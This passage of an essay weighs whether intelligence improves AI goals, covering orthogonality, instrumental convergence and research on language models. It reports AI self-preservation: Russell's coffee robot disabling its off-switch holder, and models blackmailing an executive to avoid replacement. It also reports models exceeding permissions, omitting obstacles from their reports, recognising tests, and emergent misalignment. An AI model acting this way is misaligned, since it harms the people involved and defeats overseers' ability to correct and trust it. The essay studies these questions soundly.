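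In an online discussion of this question, a defender of the orthogonality thesis compared the human evidence with the safety record of rockets. Large rockets like the Saturn V blow up less often than small ones from start-ups, but nobody should trust a hastily built rocket a hundred times larger. A critic answered that the rocket pattern has an obvious explanation, since companies test a rocket more thoroughly when an explosion would cost more. Nobody tests intelligent brains more thoroughly than other brains, so the critic argued that if intelligence itself doesn't improve people's goals, defenders should be able to explain the human pattern.

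Shared human psychology could reasonably explain the link between intelligence and moral behavior. Most people care about their families, friends and reputations, and they need other people's cooperation. An intelligent person is better at foreseeing how her actions will hurt others and herself, so she can behave better without changing her final goals. This explanation fits most of the evidence on crime, cooperation and manipulation. It fits less well with the experiment in which intelligent players returned more money to generous partners they would not meet again.

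The explanation removes a reason to expect that an intelligent AI will be decent, but it gives no reason to expect that the AI will be harmful. Training might give a machine something that has the same effect as human sympathy. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that defenders of the orthogonality thesis miss this distinction, because they start from arguments against a very strong relationship between intelligence and motives and end up expecting almost no relationship.

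Critics can also argue that competition will favour some goals over others, however many are possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) says that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist but is unlikely to last. As its understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, and it would have to resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have neither disadvantage.

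The disadvantages seem small for a system able to take over the world, and the essay concedes that a machine with a stupid goal might win before any rival could stop it. More importantly, the essay predicts that the winners will value greater intelligence and quite possibly be indifferent to people. If so, the orthogonality thesis would be a poor guide to which goals survive, but the critics would still be wrong to expect the winners to be decent.

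Selection by developers looks more promising. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI improves slowly and people delete systems that misbehave, the survivors may become friendlier, provided that the systems are not deceptive. That condition is demanding, because developers can delete a system only for misconduct they notice, and a more intelligent system would be better at hiding it. Even if the method worked, the friendliness would come from the developers' choices, so it would not show that intelligence improves goals.

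### The drive to dominate

Some optimists agree that machines will lack human motives and consider this good news. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't create a wish to dominate any more than horns do, and that people associate the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems also never went through the natural selection that gave animals an instinct to survive.

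The article added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, a point LeCun has since emphasized. In a 2023 post covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he wrote that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He expected people to design AI to resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

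His position has changed little. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He expects scientists to direct them like a staff of research assistants, and says "we will still be their boss". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports that he favours systems that pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, and that he compares the risk to that of flying. According to Brown University (2026), he regards language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, is working on a different approach. His confidence therefore depends partly on designs that are still being researched, while the AI that most people use today is built around language models.

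LeCun's remark that people who seek power are "rarely the smartest" is weaker evidence than it seems. Such people may still be well above average in intelligence, as the Nuremberg defendants were. LeCun is also comparing members of one species, whose intelligence varies within a narrow range. Humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, and they have cleared much of the chimpanzees' forest without any urge to dominate chimpanzees. If humans are a poor reference class for machines, that equally weakens LeCun's inference from office politics and the critics' inference from crime statistics.

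LeCun's argument also depends on intelligence and drives being separable. He and Zador wrote that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", which is close to Bostrom's thesis. The reasoning rules out built-in kindness too, as Pinker's similar remarks about dominance do, because natural selection produced parental love and sympathy as well as ambition. LeCun can still hope that engineers will give machines good goals, but his argument doesn't support the idea that intelligence will supply them.

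### Russell's coffee robot

A machine with no urge to dominate could still have a reason to seek power. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. An agent will usually get more of what it wants if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal and has more resources. Bostrom points out that nobody would normally say that people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns. They do it because it saves them trouble, whatever else they want.

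Russell used this idea against LeCun and Zador in a public exchange on Facebook after their article appeared. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch it off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot's best plan is to press the button, even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or an instinct to survive.

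If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the person switches the robot off is *q*, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *q* on average. Pressing the button is worth 1, which is better whenever *q* is above zero.

Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Each answer adds a term to the calculation. If *r* is the chance that retaliation stops the robot and *c* is a penalty in its objective for harming someone, pressing the button is worth 1 − *r* − *c*. The robot will leave the person alone as long as *r* + *c* is greater than *q*.

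So Russell was right about the problem he had set, and LeCun and Zador were right that a robot in different circumstances would behave differently. The remaining question is how large *r* and *c* would be for a real machine. The risk of retaliation shrinks as the machine becomes more powerful than the people around it. A penalty, like a long list of goals, protects only what its designers thought to include. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and leave everybody alive. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

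LeCun also argued that the robot would lose its reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. But Bostrom had already argued that an agent designed to make only 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking its count. Each check would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded, so it might go on acquiring resources for more checks if it had no better use for those resources.

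The two sides came closest to agreeing about mistaken objectives. LeCun said that people can correct a bad objective, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell took this as proof that a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable because societies revise laws and incentives all the time. He agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, and thought the remaining disagreement might be about the risk of accidentally building a system dangerous enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

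Instrumental convergence makes that risk harder to dismiss, because a machine would have reason to resist correction, just as a paperclip maximiser would to keep its goal. Facebook's software did not try to stop engineers from changing its objective, but a system that understood what they were doing might.

LeCun also objected that instrumental reasons must be weak compared with built-in drives, or else orangutans would try to dominate. Orangutans show that an intelligent animal can live without seeking much power. But an orangutan could do little with extra power and cannot make elaborate plans to get it. Bostrom expects agents to become better at recognising instrumental reasons as they become more intelligent.

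If that is right, the human pattern could be reversed in some machines. An agent that was indifferent to people and had little to fear from them might behave worse as it became more intelligent, because it would notice more ways to benefit from harming them. Developers may not build such an agent, but the possibility means we cannot assume that the correlation will have the same direction in machines as in humans.

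### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people with no stake in this debate seem to share the critics' expectation. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 participants on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that suits the results.

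Four pilot studies dealt only with AI. In one, participants who read an expert's optimistic account of how intelligent AI would become expected it to be more moral than did those who read a pessimistic account. The five main studies compared a fictional system called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In one, participants read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI as either extremely high or very low in intelligence, then rated from 1 to 7 how moral they expected him or it to be. They gave higher ratings to the intelligent versions of both.

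To test whether these participants meant only that an intelligent agent would understand morality better, Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to treat intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

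In one study that used these questions, participants rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that raised intelligence from very low to superhuman. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.5 points for both, while ratings of moral motivation rose by about 1.75 points for OmegaAI and 0.84 for Tom. The final study asked directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, and participants expected moral motivation to increase by similar amounts for Tom and OmegaAI.

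Participants generally trusted AI more when it was more intelligent. Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in some studies and less dangerous in others, and sometimes it made no difference. In the final study, participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

These results measure only people's intuition, so they could have been the same whether intelligent AI systems were kind or murderous. The participants were also mostly British, and they judged short descriptions rather than systems they had used. Still, it makes some sense to expect more moral motivation after a breakthrough, because an agent of very low intelligence may not understand fairness well enough to care about it.

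The comparison with Tom is harder to justify. In the studies that asked for ratings before and after a breakthrough, participants expected greater intelligence to improve OmegaAI's morality more than Tom's. Yet Tom presumably has ordinary human feelings and has to live among other people, so there is more reason to expect greater intelligence to improve his morality than OmegaAI's.

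## What language models show about knowing and caring

Language models weaken the argument that machines are too unlike people for the human evidence to apply. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, then train it further, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. The model has no childhood or body, but it learns from much of what people have written about kindness, loyalty and cruelty. It might therefore inherit some human motives, as Bostrom thought a detailed copy of a brain could.

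### Why orthogonality might fail for language models

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. The argument starts from the fact that no agent can examine every possible course of action. A chess player with about 30 moves at each of 60 turns would face roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Animals cope with it because evolution has made them notice what matters to their survival, so their knowledge and values developed together.

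Heylighen thinks language models rely on human judgement about what matters. A model chooses each word from those that would plausibly come next. Most writers recommend what their readers find acceptable, so a plausible answer will usually be factually correct and morally good. Developers strengthen this tendency when they reward answers that satisfy users.

Heylighen imagines asking a very intelligent model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. The model might propose new molecular techniques, which might work on living tissue. But Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero, because almost nothing in human writing makes that a sensible continuation. The same constraint would apply to every intermediate step, so the model would not try to seize power merely because power would help in principle.

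This is a good reason to doubt that an innocent request would lead a language model to the paperclip scenario. It is a weaker argument against orthogonality in general, because Heylighen uses "values" to mean any systematic preference. An agent needs some way to pick out promising options, but the preferences it uses need not be moral. Chess programs, for example, handle the huge number of possible games by learning which positions look strong. A paperclip maximiser could learn equally well which options are likely to produce more paperclips. Heylighen also objects that it could never list every obstacle to its plans, but people become rich and powerful without such a list.

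Whether a continuation is plausible also depends on the text so far. Human writing includes thrillers, propaganda and the emails of fraudsters, and a good predictor must be able to continue those too. Suppose 1% of the writers a model learned from were malicious, and a certain opening is 100 times as likely to come from a malicious writer as from anyone else. Given that opening, the model should put the chance that the writer is malicious at about 50%. A more skilful predictor would infer this more reliably and imitate the malicious writer more convincingly.

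So if language models are usually decent, that is because of the people who wrote the text and the developers who chose what to reward. This still matters for the likelihood claim, because training on human writing is a realistic method and may produce good goals. But the critics' argument depends on intelligence itself helping to produce those goals, and in this case it would not.

### Understanding values and holding them

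Some psychopaths can tell right from wrong but aren't moved by it, which suggests that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. In his 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asked how much the knowledge matters on its own.

Barnett was addressing Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned that human values are too complicated to write down. Yudkowsky's example was a genie that gets someone's mother out of a building but doesn't keep her alive, and Soares's was Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. By 2023, GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Barnett inferred that MIRI had overestimated how hard it would be to specify human values in a form a machine could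 use, since developers could ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, and he agreed that making a machine care was a separate problem.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligent systems to have trouble modelling reality accurately. Soares recalled that people had always assumed an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they valued, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger had argued in an essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, that programmers have to write a system's goal while their own understanding is poor, and that their mistakes will still govern the system after it becomes wise enough to recognise them. MIRI's research agenda compared this to human evolution and argued that people who learn that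 natural selection made sex pleasant so that they would reproduce do not suddenly find contraception abhorrent.

They are right that understanding a value is not the same as holding it. But Bensinger's argument fits a machine whose programmers write its goal before it learns about the world. With a language model, the order is largely reversed. By the time developers start rewarding fairness, the model already has a detailed idea of what people mean by the word, so the developers have a better target for training. Soares accepted that one reason for pessimism does not apply to language models, namely that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI with little exposure to it.

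However, developers can reward only what they see. A model that gives fair answers because it values fairness would earn the same reward as one that gives them because evaluators like them.

### Moral concepts inside models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines the inner workings of 14 models from four families, as well as their answers. It uses a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

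As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Yu and colleagues recorded these points while models processed short scenarios about one kind of wrong, such as cruelty, and took the average. They then subtracted the average for other scenarios. For cruelty, the result was an arrow in the direction associated with care in the model. To check the arrows, they compared them with Reddit posts that people had sorted into the same moral categories. When they added an arrow to a model's internal numbers as it ran, its moral judgements shifted in the predicted way.

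*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied three smaller models trained only to predict text. The arrows for six moral categories had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, or an angle of about 75 degrees. For a matched set of non-moral concepts, the average was 0.013, or just over 89 degrees. The models therefore seem to represent the moral categories as distinct but related, and this pattern appeared early in training. The study used only 40 sentence pairs per category and did not test whether the arrows affect what the models do.

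Yu and colleagues' steering experiment gives better evidence that moral concepts help produce a model's judgements, rather than the model just repeating moral phrases. This slightly weakens the likelihood claim, because developers who want a decent system have something to build on. But a model can have a concept of fairness without being motivated to act fairly, just as a swindler can understand fairness and still cheat. Researchers can also subtract an arrow instead of adding it. If doing so can reduce a model's concern for others without damaging its other abilities, that would fit what the possibility claim leads us to expect.

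### Doing what it calls wrong

Heylighen expects safety training to stop a model from, for example, digging up blackmail material on a user's boss to save the user's job. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested similar behavior by putting 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then went ahead. Explicit instructions against such conduct made it less common but did not stop it.

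Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates do not predict what happens in ordinary use. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what causes its behaviour. Still, the companies built these models by ordinary methods and trained them to avoid harm, so the result gives the likelihood claim some support. It also exposes a weakness in Heylighen's argument. Blackmail is a plausible next step in a story about a threatened employee and a compromising secret, so a filter for plausibility would not exclude it.

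### Whether more capable models behave better

If intelligence improves goals, more capable models should behave better, other things being equal. Most comparisons so far have looked at models' moral opinions, which are easier to measure than their behavior.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. In one, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company has done. The models rated each act from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4. On average, they were harsher than the Americans about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

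A critic of the orthogonality thesis could call this moral progress, since Pinker and Aaronson credit better reasoning with roughly this greater concern for care and fairness. Someone who values loyalty and authority would disagree. The pattern also differs from the one in the British survey, where people with higher cognitive ability rated all six kinds of moral value as less important. Kirgis found that models from the same developer tended to resemble one another, which suggests that developers' training practices explain part of the result, but he could not separate the effect of training from the effect of ability.

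In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, of 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They scored the models and each country's respondents on the same ten values and measured how far apart they were. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most of the models were further than that from even the closest country. The researchers also found that advanced models clustered tightly around what they describe as idealised, positive values, and they attribute this to the way developers train models to be stable and controllable. So a model can learn from human writing and still end up with opinions unlike those of any national population.

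An AI with strange motives need not be dangerous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions safely and refuses opportunities to go rogue, not one that shares people's long-term aims closely enough to be trusted with the future. Strange motives might be enough for that. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no person would make. Carlsmith still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems more intelligent than people.

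Heylighen cites studies in which models that reason better also reason better about morality. But *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) found that neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science reliably predicted how well it reasoned about morality. The benchmark uses more than 23,000 criteria to judge models' reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios. Even good moral reasoning does not guarantee good conduct, as the blackmail test shows.

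Tests of OpenAI's recent models come closer to measuring conduct. One tests whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI normally adds, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the newer model was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

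The next models showed no such improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, presents two models that give better results on demanding tasks. According to their safety report, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work.

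If greater intelligence had caused the first improvement, we would expect at least a small further gain from the second. OpenAI had also worked specifically on alignment before releasing GPT-6 Astra, which may explain why the model's behavior improved so much. Two steps by one company cannot settle the question, but they provide little evidence for the critics' view.

Similar scores may even hide a decline, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that such tests will become more misleading as models improve. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is like the selfish player who cooperates only while cheating would make her lose future rounds.

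### Emergent misalignment

Comparisons between models leave it unclear whether ability or training made the difference. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this difficulty in *Emergent Misalignment* by slightly changing the training of a capable model. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 further examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming.

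On a selected set of these questions, the model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. This effect, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly across unrelated tasks, is now called emergent misalignment. The same code did not make the model malicious when the user in the training examples said he needed it for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect.

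Betley and colleagues left incoherent answers out of their count, and a follow-up made it less likely that the models gave misaligned answers because the extra training had damaged them. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport. Up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, while about 99% were coherent. This coherence rules out that the models had simply broken down, but it is a modest test of ability, since a model could write fluently and still have become worse at mathematics.

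These experiments support the possibility claim, at least at the level of ability these models have. After a little extra training, GPT-4o was still fluent and knowledgeable but sometimes malicious, so its abilities did not preserve its good conduct. The experiments do not show that it acquired a harmful final goal, because most of its answers were still harmless and the malicious ones could have come from playing a part.

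The evidence on the likelihood claim is more mixed. Worryingly, developers could make a model malicious by accident, through a flaw in a small set of training examples. But GPT-4o was decent before anyone tampered with it, and decent conduct may be the usual result of training on human text and then rewarding helpful answers. Repairs can also take little training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour. It also identified an internal feature, associated with morally dubious characters, that strongly controlled the misalignment.

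The breadth of the effect is a reason for some optimism, because good training might spread as widely as bad training does. Training on bad code affected more than the model's code, which suggests that its values are not separate items on a list. The training seems to have changed the model's estimate of what sort of character it was playing, much as a suspicious opening changes a predictor's guess about the writer. Yudkowsky, who is known for his pessimism about AI, called the discovery possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He thought it suggested that good things were becoming tangled together inside the model, including skills such as writing secure code.

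This is the closest research on models has come to the link the critics want, because it connects a kind of competence with decency in a machine. But the model probably learned the connection from human writing, in which people who hide security holes in other people's code usually mean harm. A system that gained most of its ability another way, such as by trial and error on tasks a computer can grade, might never learn it.
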